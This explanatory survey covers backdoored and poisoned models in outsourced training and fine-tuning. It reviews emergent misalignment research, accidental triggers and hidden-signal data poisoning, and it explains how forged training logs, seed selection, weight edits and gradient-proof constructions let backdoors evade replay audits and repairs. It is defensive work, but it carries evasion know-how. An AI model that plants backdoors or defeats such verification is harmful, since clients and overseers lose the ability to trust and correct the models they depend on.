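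Average scores across the datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Twelve of the datasets had a control with the same prompts but good answers, and these controls scored close to zero. So the bad answers caused most of the change, but its size depended heavily on θ₀.

Both extreme results call for some caution. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may just be mistakes. Qwen may have resisted because the training method, LoRA, left out part of the network in 48 of the model's 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they can't say how much the scores would change with another random seed.

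Most of this evidence comes from data that researchers generated with other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text related to misaligned behaviour and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content turned into synthetic instructions and responses did. It isn't clear whether the format or the synthetic origin made the difference. The format would be the more worrying explanation for fine-tuning services, because OpenAI asks customers for prompts and responses.

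### Evidence inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-4o's internal activity and found patterns associated with particular kinds of character. One pattern, for a "toxic persona", is most active on text by morally questionable speakers. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers suggest that the model learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers makes the characters more active, because they would give those answers, and the model adopts the rest of their behaviour too.

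*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this account. Removing a small set of persona-related directions from a model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which test questions it would later answer badly.

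Unlike a customer, a provider has the model's weights from before and after training, so it can compare them as a white-box test for poisoning. In the OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, the toxic-persona pattern became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero. A provider also controls the training code, so it could block the relevant directions during training. However, a provider checking an unfamiliar upload usually wouldn't know what misbehaviour to look for, as Wang and colleagues did.

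### Triggers that nobody chose

Mixing good data with the bad, or training on good data afterwards, seems to be an easy repair. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer.

Dubiński and colleagues found that such repairs can leave the problem in place for some inputs. They mixed insecure code with harmless conversations in different proportions and trained at least three models on each mixture. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they asked the same questions in a format that resembled the coding data, the rate was 22.3%.

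Adding the harmless data afterwards worked better. After 10,000 harmless conversations, GPT-4o's misalignment rate on the code-formatted questions was 0.41%, compared with zero for the original model.

The teaching control data from the 2025 study can cause some misalignment, although it had seemed not to. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven GPT-4.1 models on it. The models behaved well on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question had an educational framing similar to that of the training data. GPT-4o models trained on the same data did so only 0.3% of the time. Models trained on secure code stayed close to zero in both settings.

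In effect, these models have backdoors whose triggers nobody chose. An honest customer could create one by accident, and the provider's standard tests might not include the format that triggers it. A customer who fine-tunes a model on coding data should test its general behaviour both in ordinary conversations and in ones that look like the coding data.

### Data from someone else

An honest customer may buy its examples, collect them from users or generate them with another company's model, so it controls the whole file it uploads but not the source of every example. If a third party has poisoned a small part of the file, the customer is in the same position as the bank with tampered records, and the provider is an honest trainer.

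Reading the data may do little to help the customer find a problem. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, describes a misaligned GPT-4.1 model that generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every answer containing a number with known bad associations, such as 666 or the California penal code number for murder. Training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment. A customer who read the file would have seen only numbers, and a provider screening for hate or violence would have found nothing to flag.

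Knowing where data came from can be more useful than reading it. The provider sees only the upload, so the customer has to keep a record of the data's sources. The customer can also set aside some examples and compare the tuned model with the base model on them, as OpenAI recommends. If those examples come from the same poisoned source, they are a poor test on their own, because a model that has learned the bad behaviour might score well on them.

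### A base model that the customer can't inspect

A customer with clean data still depends on the provider for the initial parameters θ₀ and the learning algorithm A. The customer can only query the model, and queries wouldn't reveal a backdoor like the signature check that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

Comparing the tuned model with the base model can reveal what fine-tuning changed, but it may miss a backdoor that was already in the base model, because both models may have it and give the same bad answers.

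OpenAI's job record includes the random seed, the batch size, and the number of passes and tokens trained on. The customer can't use these details to check the work, because the provider writes the record and the job can't be rerun without the base model's weights. The customer also can't keep the tuned model to examine later, because it stops working when the provider retires the base model. A customer who doesn't want to rely on trust therefore needs some form of proof from the provider, although none of this is evidence that commercial providers tamper with their models.

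### Whether to call it poisoning

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, complain that researchers use "poisoning" to mean several things. They define data poisoning as giving bad data to a victim who trains on it with the victim's own procedure. A malicious customer's upload fits that definition, with the provider as the victim. Wang and colleagues also count attacks through a fine-tuning service as data poisoning. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, put poisoning and "harmful fine-tuning" in the same broad class but list them separately.

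The usual terms for data poisoning don't fit this case well. NIST defines data poisoning as control of part of the training data, but this customer controls the entire upload, so a poison fraction of 100% doesn't measure how hard the attack was. The customer also doesn't need a trigger, since they may want harmful answers all the time.

The bigger difficulty with calling this poisoning is that the customer gets the model it asked for. OpenAI has a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, trained to answer every request, which it uses for internal evaluations. It would be odd to call that model poisoned, because its owner wanted it that way. The same is true of a copy of Llama 2 that someone downloads and trains at home to stop refusing, even if they later use it to do harm. But on a hosted service, the provider agreed to train a model within its policies, and the customer deceived it.

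A writer can reasonably call a malicious upload "poisoning" as long as they name the provider as the victim. "Harmful fine-tuning" is clearer, because it reserves "data poisoning" for cases where someone corrupts a model against the wishes of the person who ordered it. Neither term suits the damage from ordinary datasets like Alpaca, which involved no attacker.

A provider often can't tell from the file whether the customer wrote the harmful examples or a contractor secretly added them. OpenAI's message about a failed category would help an honest customer find the contractor's examples, but it would also show a malicious customer what the tests had detected.

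## Proving that a training run was done as agreed

A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service receives a job record that it has no way to check. Verifiable training aims to give clients something better. The provider produces evidence that

θ = A(D; r)

holds for the delivered weights θ, where A and D are the algorithm and dataset that the parties agreed on, and r consists of random numbers that they fixed or generated by an agreed method. If the evidence is sound, Snoogle can't train on poisoned records, change the loss or edit the weights, and then pass off the result as the model the bank ordered.

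### Commitments

To check that the provider used D, an auditor needs a fixed D to check against. The bank's customers would object if it published their loan records, so it can instead publish a commitment, which is a short code computed from the data. The code doesn't reveal the records, and nobody can later produce different records that match it.

The usual construction is a Merkle tree. The bank computes a hash of each record, hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, called the root. Changing one digit in one loan changes the root. With 10,000 records, this takes 14 rounds of pairing, so the provider can show that a loan belongs to the dataset by revealing it along with at most 14 hashes. Loan records are fairly easy to guess, and an outsider could test a guess by hashing it, so the bank should add a long random number to each record before hashing it.

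If Snoogle computes the root, it can commit to a poisoned dataset and then truthfully prove that it trained on that dataset. If the bank computes the root from its own records and accepts only proofs that refer to that root, Snoogle gains nothing by adding records to its copy. The outlier check by Tran and colleagues also becomes useful again, because the bank knows that the model learned from the same data the bank holds.

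The provider can commit to the weights in the same way, so the client can confirm that the proof covers the file it receives.

### Logging the run and replaying parts of it

The simplest way to check a training run is to repeat it, but a client able to do this wouldn't need a provider. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed repeating only parts of the run. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to check the work of untrusted machines that share a training job.

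During training, the provider saves the weights every k steps and records which examples went into each batch, along with the settings and signatures of the data. The verifier picks a saved set of weights, Wₜ, and runs the next k steps with the recorded batches. This gives its own version of the next saved weights, W′ₜ₊ₖ. It accepts the segment if

distance(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) < δ

The tolerance δ is necessary because honest replays rarely match exactly. Computers round after every operation, so the order of additions matters. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 equals 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) equals 0.6. Different graphics processors add numbers in different orders, and the discrepancies grow over many steps. The verifier has to set δ above these discrepancies but far below the distance between two separately trained models.

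Jia and colleagues also suggested saving work by checking only the largest updates in each pass through the data, since they expected forged logs to contain large jumps.

Other researchers soon forged logs that passed verification. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes an attacker who starts with a finished model and invents a series of closely spaced weights leading up to it. The attacker then alters the training examples until training on them barely changes the weights. The invented change and the change the verifier gets by replaying the step are both smaller than δ, so the verifier accepts the step.

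Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this attack needs a lenient verifier. On one image dataset, it assumed 100 steps between saved weights and a tolerance of 10%, and it failed when they made both ten times smaller. But they also built attacks that worked across different settings and needed much less computation than earlier ones. The rule of checking the largest updates is a weakness, because a forger who knows it can control which updates the verifier sees. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how deep networks train.

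Committing to the dataset would let the client block forgeries that depend on altered examples, but not every forgery that could hide a backdoor. Jia and colleagues define a successful forgery as one that takes less computation than honest training. That definition makes sense when the forger is a thief who claims to have trained a stolen model. But Snoogle may be willing to do all the honest work and more, so evidence that forging takes a lot of computation offers the bank little protection.

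### The chance of catching a few altered steps

Suppose the provider has committed to its log, and the verifier then replays each step independently with probability p. If the provider altered k steps and a replay always exposes an altered step, the chance of catching the provider is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Altered steps | Chance of detection, replaying 1% | Chance of detection, replaying 5% |
|---|---|---|
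| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The chance of detection depends on the number of altered steps and the share of the run that is replayed, not on the run's length. In a run of a million steps, 300 altered steps are only 0.03% of the total, but replaying 1% of the run catches at least one of them 95% of the time. Replay therefore works well against a provider that skips work to save money, because large savings require many altered steps and small ones aren't worth the risk. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) tested several kinds of cheating, and the only kind that ever passed did part of the training honestly. Checking 50 of 1,000 passes through the data took 6.1% of the training time.

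A provider that wants a backdoor may need to alter very few steps. In the extreme case, it trains honestly, edits the weights by hand as Hong and colleagues did, and logs the edit as one ordinary step. If the verifier replays 1% of the steps, chosen at random, it misses the edit 99 times out of 100. To catch a single altered step with 95% probability, it would have to replay 95% of the run.

A large edit might be detectable in other ways. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes replaying only a small subset of segments and running checks that take less compute on all of them, such as looking for unusual jumps in the weights or in the model's loss on held-out data. A verifier could also always replay the final steps, so the provider would have to plant the backdoor earlier and hope it survived the rest of training. These measures push the provider towards making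 many small changes, which random replay is good at catching.

Poisoned data is easier to catch this way than a direct edit. If Snoogle put one of the 250 poisoned documents from the experiments by Souly and colleagues in each of 250 steps, replaying 1% of steps would detect the poisoning about 92% of the time. Putting ten documents in each step would cut the number of altered steps to 25 and the chance of detection to 22%. But Souly and colleagues found that an attack can need more poisoned examples when they are packed together.

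### Replay audits in 2026

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, designed a replay audit for clients who pay someone to fine-tune an open model. It works as follows:

1. The client publishes the starting model, the dataset, the training rules, the random seeds and the tolerance.
2. The provider trains the model, saves the weights at regular intervals, and records commitments to them on a blockchain.
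3. A random draw, which the provider could not have predicted, picks some of the intervals. A committee replays them.
4. If every interval passes, the provider gets paid. Otherwise it loses the payment and some or all of a deposit.

The committee compares gradients instead of weights. It computes the gradient on the same batch at the weights the provider claims to have reached and at the weights from its own replay, then looks at the whole range of differences. Su and colleagues argue that common training operations, such as capping large updates, can hide a deviation in the weights, and that a single distance between two sets of weights can hide a change to only a few of them. To set the tolerance, they replayed honest runs on ten kinds of graphics processor and tripled the differences they found.

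They tested this with an attacker who knows the tolerance and pushes the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the tolerance allows. Without any check, the attack succeeded on 86% of its targets in Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters. With the gradient check, no attack succeeded, even when each interval was 2,000 steps long. At that length, a check based on the distance between weights let every attack through. In a separate test without the gradient check, an image model gave the attacker's answer on all ten chosen targets, while its accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%. The bank's acceptance test would almost certainly have missed that attack.

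Su and colleagues calculated that auditing 5% of the intervals with a committee of five would add 14.3% to the computation for a million-step run that adjusts 24.9 million of the model's weights.

The 0% success rate applies only to intervals that the committee opens. A run of a million steps has 500 intervals of 2,000 steps, and the committee opens 25 of them. A provider that cheats in one interval therefore escapes detection 95% of the time. It can alter all 2,000 steps in that interval without raising its risk of being caught, because the committee replays either all of them or none. For this kind of audit, k in the detection formula is the number of altered intervals, not steps.

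The deposit is supposed to make up for the low chance of detection. Let q be the chance of catching the provider, f the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest one, and V what the provider gains from an undetected attack, apart from its payment. Honesty pays if

deposit > (savings on training + (1 − q)V) / (q − f) − payment

Su and colleagues calculate that a 5% audit requires a deposit of about $493. Their published deposits are all close to $24 divided by the audited share, plus the committee's fee, which suggests that they count only what the provider could save by not training. A backdoor in a bank's loan classifier could be worth far more than that saving. If it were worth $1 million to Snoogle, and f were 0.5%, the deposit would have to be about $21 million.

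The method also relies on a mostly honest committee and a provider that responds to financial incentives. It offers no privacy during an audit, so the bank would have to show the committee its loan records.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) moved the replay onto the trainer's own machine, mainly so that researchers could prove which data their models had learned from. An attestation program runs alongside the training and records, at every step, a hash of the batch and fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser's internal state. A random draw made after this recording gives each step a 1% chance of being replayed. The verifier registers each run in advance and counts an abandoned run as a failure, since otherwise a cheating trainer could keep restarting until the draws missed the steps where it cheated.

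Saving all the weights at every step would be far too slow, so the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow random matrix and hashes the much smaller result. A change to the weights can go undetected only if it is spread over many of them. With this method, training a language model with 2.02 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long and 1.11 times as much memory as usual.

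The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the 1% replay rate suggests. If a change to the weights escapes the fingerprint, the replay can catch it only by comparing one randomly chosen weight. The guaranteed chance of catching one altered step is then 1% times the share of weights that changed. For a change to a tenth of the weights, this is 0.1% per step, and the chance of catching 100 such steps is 9.5% instead of 63%. Liu and Sharma tried to design changes that would escape the fingerprint in a model with 100 million parameters, but the fingerprint caught all of them. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ therefore describes the tests fairly well but overstates what the proof guarantees.

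Liu and Sharma scramble the code of the attestation program, which runs on a computer that the provider controls. Their bigger assumption is that the provider can't forge the program's behaviour, extract its code or modify it. This may be good enough for a leaderboard of research models, but Snoogle would have a much stronger reason to break the program. If it succeeded, it could certify almost any run.

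### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof can cover every step of training, so one altered step is as easy to catch as a thousand. It can also keep the data and weights private. *ZKBoost* (2026), on a popular method based on decision trees, gives three requirements for such a proof. An honest provider must always be able to produce one. Anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset that yields the committed model under the stated algorithm. The proof must not leak anything about the dataset or the model beyond the commitments.

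The provider first turns training into a long list of equations. In the earlier example with one weight for seasonal workers, each record moved the weight halfway to the record's label, so a weight of 0.5 and a label of 1 gave 0.75. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the provider multiplies everything by, say, 16,384 and rounds. The three values become 8,192, 16,384 and 12,288, and the training step becomes the equation

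2 × new weight = old weight + label

which holds because 24,576 = 8,192 + 16,384. The provider commits to the three numbers and uses cryptography to prove that they satisfy the equation without revealing them. One step of training a language model involves millions of such equations. The provider also has to show that the new weight from each step is the old weight of the next.

Proving cryptographically that a training run was done as agreed takes a lot of computation. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that most early systems handled only simple models, such as logistic regression and decision trees. *zkDL* (2023) made such proofs possible for neural networks without leaking anything about the training data or the weights. Liu and Sharma cite a proving time of under a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters. At one second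 per update, proving a million-step run would take more than 11 days for a network of that size, and their largest network is about 200 times larger.

Fine-tuning is a more promising target because the provider can leave the base model fixed and train only a small set of added weights. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) prove each step of this kind of fine-tuning and then combine the proofs into one. Proving a step took 16.8 or 31.2 seconds, depending on how many weights they added. At the lower figure, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take nearly two days, though several machines could share the work. The client can check the final proof, which is about 4 MB, on a laptop in less than 200 milliseconds.

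The provider also has to train with rounded numbers and approximate versions of some functions, because proving the training with exact ones would take too much computation. This raised perplexity by 2% to 3%. These results are hard to compare with others because the description of the experiments doesn't include the base model or its size.

Some "proofs of training" don't cover the training process. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the provider proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on a public set of texts. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that this approach is attractive because the computation it requires doesn't depend on the number of training steps. But the bank could learn roughly the same thing from its acceptance test, and a backdoored model can pass both. Before relying on a proof of training, a client should find out whether it covers every update or only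 the finished model's score.

### Interactive proofs

A verifier who can ask random questions can often check a computation with much less work than it took to perform. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a method in 1979 that does this for matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the time in training a neural network. Liu and Sharma count Freivalds's method among the precursors of their own.

Suppose the provider claims that the product of two tables of numbers, A and B, is C. The verifier picks a random list v of zeros and ones, multiplies B by v, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times v. For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), and the provider claims that C has rows (4, 6) and (10, 13). With v = (1, 1), the verifier gets (10, 22) from A and B but (10, 23) from C, so the claim is false; the last entry of C should be 12.

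Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while one such check takes three million. A wrong answer passes a check at most half the time, so its chance of passing 20 checks is less than one in a million.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest more general protocols of this kind as a defence against their own backdoors. An honest provider using a standard training algorithm could convince an efficient verifier that it had followed the algorithm, and the verifier would very probably reject a provider that had not. The provider would have to do considerably more work than training alone requires.

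Another approach checks the result without checking the procedure. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues consider a provider that claims its model is nearly as accurate as the best model of a given type. For some problems, a client can verify this claim with far fewer examples than it would need to train such a model itself. But the guarantee concerns average error, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor that affects only rare inputs.

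### Secure hardware

The provider can also train the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor designed so that even the computer's owner can't see or change what happens in it. The chip computes a hash of the program it loads and signs the hash with a built-in key. The client checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the agreed training code, and only then sends its encrypted data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a certificate that a particular output came from running a particular program on a particular input.

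Secure hardware does the ordinary computation with some added protection, so it is much faster than a cryptographic proof. Akgül and colleagues offer it as an option. When they placed the code that selects the batches and oversees the training inside a protected environment, training became 3% to 6% slower. This doesn't show how much protecting a whole training run would slow it, because they generally left the gradients and other intermediate values outside the protected environment.

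The client has to trust the chip's design and its manufacturer's keys. Su and colleagues cite recent work in which AI programs on secure hardware remained exposed to attacks through the processor's internal behaviour or the surrounding machine. This is especially concerning in delegated training, because the suspected attacker is the service provider, which owns the machine and can experiment on it for as long as it likes.

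| System | What it checks | Scale | Extra cost | What the client must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVIG (Su and colleagues) | Replay of 5% of intervals | 24.9 million trained weights in a 4-billion-parameter model | 14.3% more computing | Most of the committee, the tolerance, and the deposit as a deterrent |
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | Replay of 1% of steps | 2.02 billion parameters | At most 19% more time and 11% more memory | That the provider can't break the attestation program |
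| Verifiable fine-tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | Proof of every step | A small set of added weights; base model not named | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving per step | The cryptography and the approximations |

### Who chooses the random numbers

Any of these methods can confirm that the provider used a particular r without showing that r was random. A provider that plants a backdoor by changing only the random numbers still runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, so every step will match when the run is replayed.

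The simplest remedy that Goldwasser and colleagues list is for the client to supply the random numbers. It can send a short seed, which both sides expand with the same standard generator. OVIG is similar, since its client publishes the seeds with the rest of the task. Alternatively, the provider can prove that it drew the numbers correctly.

The remaining option is to have several servers generate the numbers together, which works as long as at least one is honest. To produce a random digit, each server picks a digit and publishes a commitment to it. Once all the commitments are public, the servers reveal their digits, add them up and keep the last digit of the sum. If they picked 7, 2 and 5, the result is 4. Without the commitments, the last server to reveal its digit could choose the result. Because the commitments make every server choose before seeing the others' digits, one server that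 picks at random is enough to make every result equally likely.

Training Witnesses does not rule out a backdoor hidden in the starting weights. The verifier sees these weights, and Liu and Sharma assume that the provider can't hide large amounts of information in them without inspection finding it. But the backdoor for random Fourier features needs only a short key, hidden in starting weights that look normal to any efficient examiner.

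A provider that chooses its own seed can also cheat without any cryptography, by training the model fifty times with different seeds and delivering the version it likes best. The fifty medical-imaging models that Lockfisch and colleagues trained for each pairing differed only in their seeds, and each would have passed a replay audit. The client should therefore choose the seed itself, after the parties have agreed on D and A, and accept only one run.

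### A valid proof of a bad run

A proof that Snoogle trained on the bank's records doesn't help if the corrupt clerk edited them first. The bank computes its commitment from the edited file, Snoogle trains on it as agreed, and the proof is valid even though the model is backdoored. Recording where each example came from helps only partly, because, as Allen and colleagues note, a trusted computer can confirm that data came from a particular website but not that the website's content is correct.

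Secure joint computation has the same limit. Helen, a system that Zheng, Popa and colleagues presented in 2019, lets several organisations train a linear model together without showing one another their data. Even if all but one of them cheat, they can't read the honest organisation's records or pass off a wrong result as the correct one. Each organisation must commit to its data and use the same data throughout, but it can commit to false records from the start. If several banks used Helen to train a loan classifier, for example, one of them could poison it this way. Zheng and colleagues state that Helen doesn't prevent such poisoning.

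A hosted fine-tuning service could prove, without revealing its weights, that it started from a committed base model and trained on the customer's file. The customer would then know that the provider hadn't tampered with the fine-tuning. The proof covers only the fine-tuning, so it wouldn't rule out a backdoor already in the base model.

The algorithm can be harmful too. If the agreed code includes Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's malicious loss computation, the provider can run it faithfully and produce a valid proof. Training Witnesses allows the training code to stay secret, in which case the verifier learns only that the trainer used the same code throughout. Liu and Sharma limit the size of that code so that nobody can hide a dataset in it, but the code for a backdoor loss can be short. To protect itself, a client has to read the code, or have someone it trusts read it, before training starts.

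This assumes that the client can tell good training code from bad, and many clients hire a provider because they can't. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this a more serious problem than the computation the proofs require, and they leave it to future work. A provider hired for its expertise can prove only that it followed the training procedure it chose.

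## Which defences remain when someone else trains the model

If Snoogle doesn't prove how it trained the loan classifier, the bank has to inspect, repair or work around the model it receives. Researchers have published many defences against backdoors, but each requires a certain kind of access, and some work only for the party that trains the model.

Filtering suspicious examples out of a dataset helps only if the provider trains on the filtered version. A malicious provider can also skip robust training, which limits the influence of any small group of examples. One such method splits the data into, say, 50 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote, so one fake record can corrupt only one vote. Searching a finished model for a backdoor usually requires its weights, and repairing it requires the weights and some clean data. Smoothing, which adds noise to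 the inputs, requires only the ability to query the model.

The table shows who can run each kind of defence.

| Arrangement | Data filtering and robust training | Inspecting the weights | Repairing the weights | Smoothing the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client trains on outside data | Client | Client | Client, if it has some data it trusts | Client |
| Client sends data and a specification | Client can filter what it sends; only the provider can train on it | Client, if it receives the weights | Client, if it receives the weights and kept some clean data | Client |
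| Client sends only a task | Provider | Client, if it receives the weights | Client, if it receives the weights and has clean data of its own | Client |
| Honest provider trains on a customer's upload | Provider; customer can filter before uploading | Provider | Provider | Provider or customer |

### Filtering the data

Spectral signatures, the outlier check by Tran and colleagues, is a data filter. The user trains a network on the suspect data and records the list of numbers that a late layer produces for each image with a given label, such as "bird". The user then finds the direction in which these lists vary most and scores each image by the squared distance of its list from the average along that direction. The user deletes the images with the highest scores and retrains.

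The check works when the network has learned the trigger as a strong signal for the label, because this separates the poisoned images from the others. When Tran and colleagues added planes with a trigger to the bird images, their measure of spread along the main direction rose from 1,194 to 1,613. The same check failed on raw pixels.

They also prove that the deletion succeeds if the squared distance between the average clean image and the average poisoned one, as the network represents them, is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the images with that label and σ² is an upper limit on the variance in any direction. To meet this condition, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart at a share of 5%, and about 24 at 1%. The check can succeed with less separation, but the condition is harder to meet when the attacker uses less poison.

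In the 2018 experiments, filtering and retraining brought the error rate on triggered images to within 1% of a clean network's. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filtering check on poisoned images with no visible trigger and no wrong labels. Each test had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the check was set to flag 135. For most pairs of classes it found no poisoned images, even though the researchers had specified which class to examine.

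In both papers, the user trains the network. A bank that outsources would also need proof that Snoogle trained on the filtered records.

### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse, the detector that Hong and colleagues evaded with large patches, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the delivered model. For each class, it uses gradients to find the smallest patch that makes the model assign nearly every image to that class. Without a backdoor, this patch is normally large. If nine classes need between 88 and 110 pixels and the tenth needs only 9, the tenth is probably the backdoor's target, and its patch roughly resembles the trigger.

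The bank's classifier only approves or refuses, so it has no group of normal classes for comparison. The search also assumes that one small patch works on every input. An amount ending in 37.19 fits that assumption, but a digital signature is different for every application. The key to the random Fourier backdoor does work on every input, but the proof of undetectability also covers this kind of search. The bank also can't rely on Kaneko's result about recovering rules taught through labels, because recovery requires labelled examples of the trigger.

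In newer work on inspection, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tried three detectors, which did little better than chance. But researchers who propose an attack usually design it to escape detection, so this result is weak evidence of how well the detectors would work against a careless provider.

### Pruning and retraining

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) adopts the 2017 threat model for outsourced training. Its repair builds on Gu and colleagues' finding that some neurons respond only to the trigger. The client runs clean held-out examples through the network and measures the average activity of each neuron in a late layer. The client then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on the clean examples falls below a chosen limit.

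Liu and colleagues removed neurons from one layer in each of three backdoored networks, stopping when accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. The attack's success rate fell from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The backdoors stopped working only after they had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. A client that doesn't know the trigger can't tell when it has removed enough.

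A provider that expects pruning can make the backdoor use the same neurons as ordinary inputs. Liu and colleagues built such an attack and responded by having the client briefly retrain the pruned network on clean data. In some cases, this combination cut the attack's success rate to 0% while accuracy fell by only 0.4%. Retraining without pruning is less reliable because a neuron that is inactive on all the clean data gets no gradient, so its weights stay the same.

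All three of those backdoors came from poisoned training data. Hong et al. and Eggen et al. instead made backdoors by editing weights, and these largely survived the repairs the researchers tried.

### Networks that gradient descent can't change

The signature backdoor can also survive retraining. Clean examples don't carry valid signatures, so the checking routine gives the same negative result on all the data the client uses. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that, in most natural versions, the gradients inside the routine are then zero. Retraining therefore adjusts only the rest of the classifier.

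They also prove that a provider can convert any network into one that gives the same answers but that gradient descent can't change. The provider uses units that output exactly 0 or 1, places three copies of the network side by side, and adds a final unit that outputs 1 if the three answers add up to at least 1.5.

Suppose all three copies output 1, for a total of 3. Changing one weight in one copy can flip only that copy's output, which lowers the total to 2, so the final output is still 1. The final unit also tolerates a small change to any one of its weights. Since no small change to a single weight affects the final output, every gradient is zero, whatever data or loss the client uses, and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. The new network is about three times as large as the original and has one extra layer.

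This trick is easier to notice than the signature check. A client who specified the architecture would see the extra copies. Any client could also retrain the network on deliberately wrong labels, and would have good reason to reject it if no weights changed. With a signature check, most of the classifier still learns normally. Pruning might remove the check if its output neuron is inactive on clean data, but the provider could design the check to avoid this too. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the random Fourier backdoor can be made to survive retraining.

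### Adding noise to the input

In smoothing, the client leaves the model unchanged and averages its answers to many copies of an input, each with different random noise added. The bank could submit each application 100 times, changing the requested amount by a random sum of up to $50 each time. Hardly any of the amounts would end in 37.19, so the average would be close to the classifier's ordinary answer.

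Goldwasser and colleagues analyse smoothing for a model h whose score lies between −1 and 1. The smoothed model h̃ averages h over normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in each input. For any two inputs x and x′,

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · distance(x, x′)

This is true of any h, including one built by an attacker. To keep the trigger from changing the score by more than 0.5, σ must be about 7.7 times the distance that the trigger moves the input. Estimating the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes a moderate number of queries, about 740 noisy copies, however many input variables the model has.

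Noise also blurs real differences between applicants. Suppose the correct score changes by at most L per unit of distance and the inputs are spread evenly over some region. Smoothing can then add up to 2Lσ√d to the average error, where d is the number of features in each input.

In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, L is d^(−3/4) and σ is the model's original error times d^(1/4), so smoothing at most triples the error. With 10,000 inputs and an original error of 0.05, σ is 0.5. The formula then guarantees a change in score below 0.25 only if the trigger moves the input by about 0.03 or less. The keys to the random Fourier backdoor are all longer than 2, far beyond that limit. Smoothing may work better in practice than this worst-case guarantee, and a client can measure the loss of accuracy on held-out data before deciding whether to use it.

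A provider that knows σ can choose a larger trigger. It can also encode the signature with an error-correcting code, which keeps it readable after moderate noise. The guarantee therefore helps only when the noise is much larger than the trigger, and that much noise may make the model useless.

Smoothing also depends on the model being mostly right about inputs close to the one being classified. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, note that a provider can corrupt a whole neighbourhood of inputs. They imagine a tax office that buys a fraud detector with a secret whitelist. If the detector clears everything a whitelisted person files, adding noise to the figures doesn't change the result.

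### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose running the model on other inputs and using those outputs to work out the answer for the original input. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see.

Suppose a model has one input, x, between 0 and 1, and the correct score is 2 + 3x. The provider has made the model return 9 instead of 3.2 when x is 0.4. To score 0.4, the client queries the model at two random points, say 0.7 and 0.9, and gets 4.1 and 4.7. The line through those points has a slope of 3 and gives 3.2 at x = 0.4. The client repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median, so an occasional wrong answer doesn't change the result.

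When inputs have many dimensions, the client picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the input it wants to score. Each point on its own must look like a random draw from the ordinary inputs. The model is accurate on most of those, so both answers are probably good, whichever input the provider targeted. The client can't choose the second point evenly along the line, because almost all the volume of a ball with many dimensions is near its surface. It has to choose points near the far end much more often.

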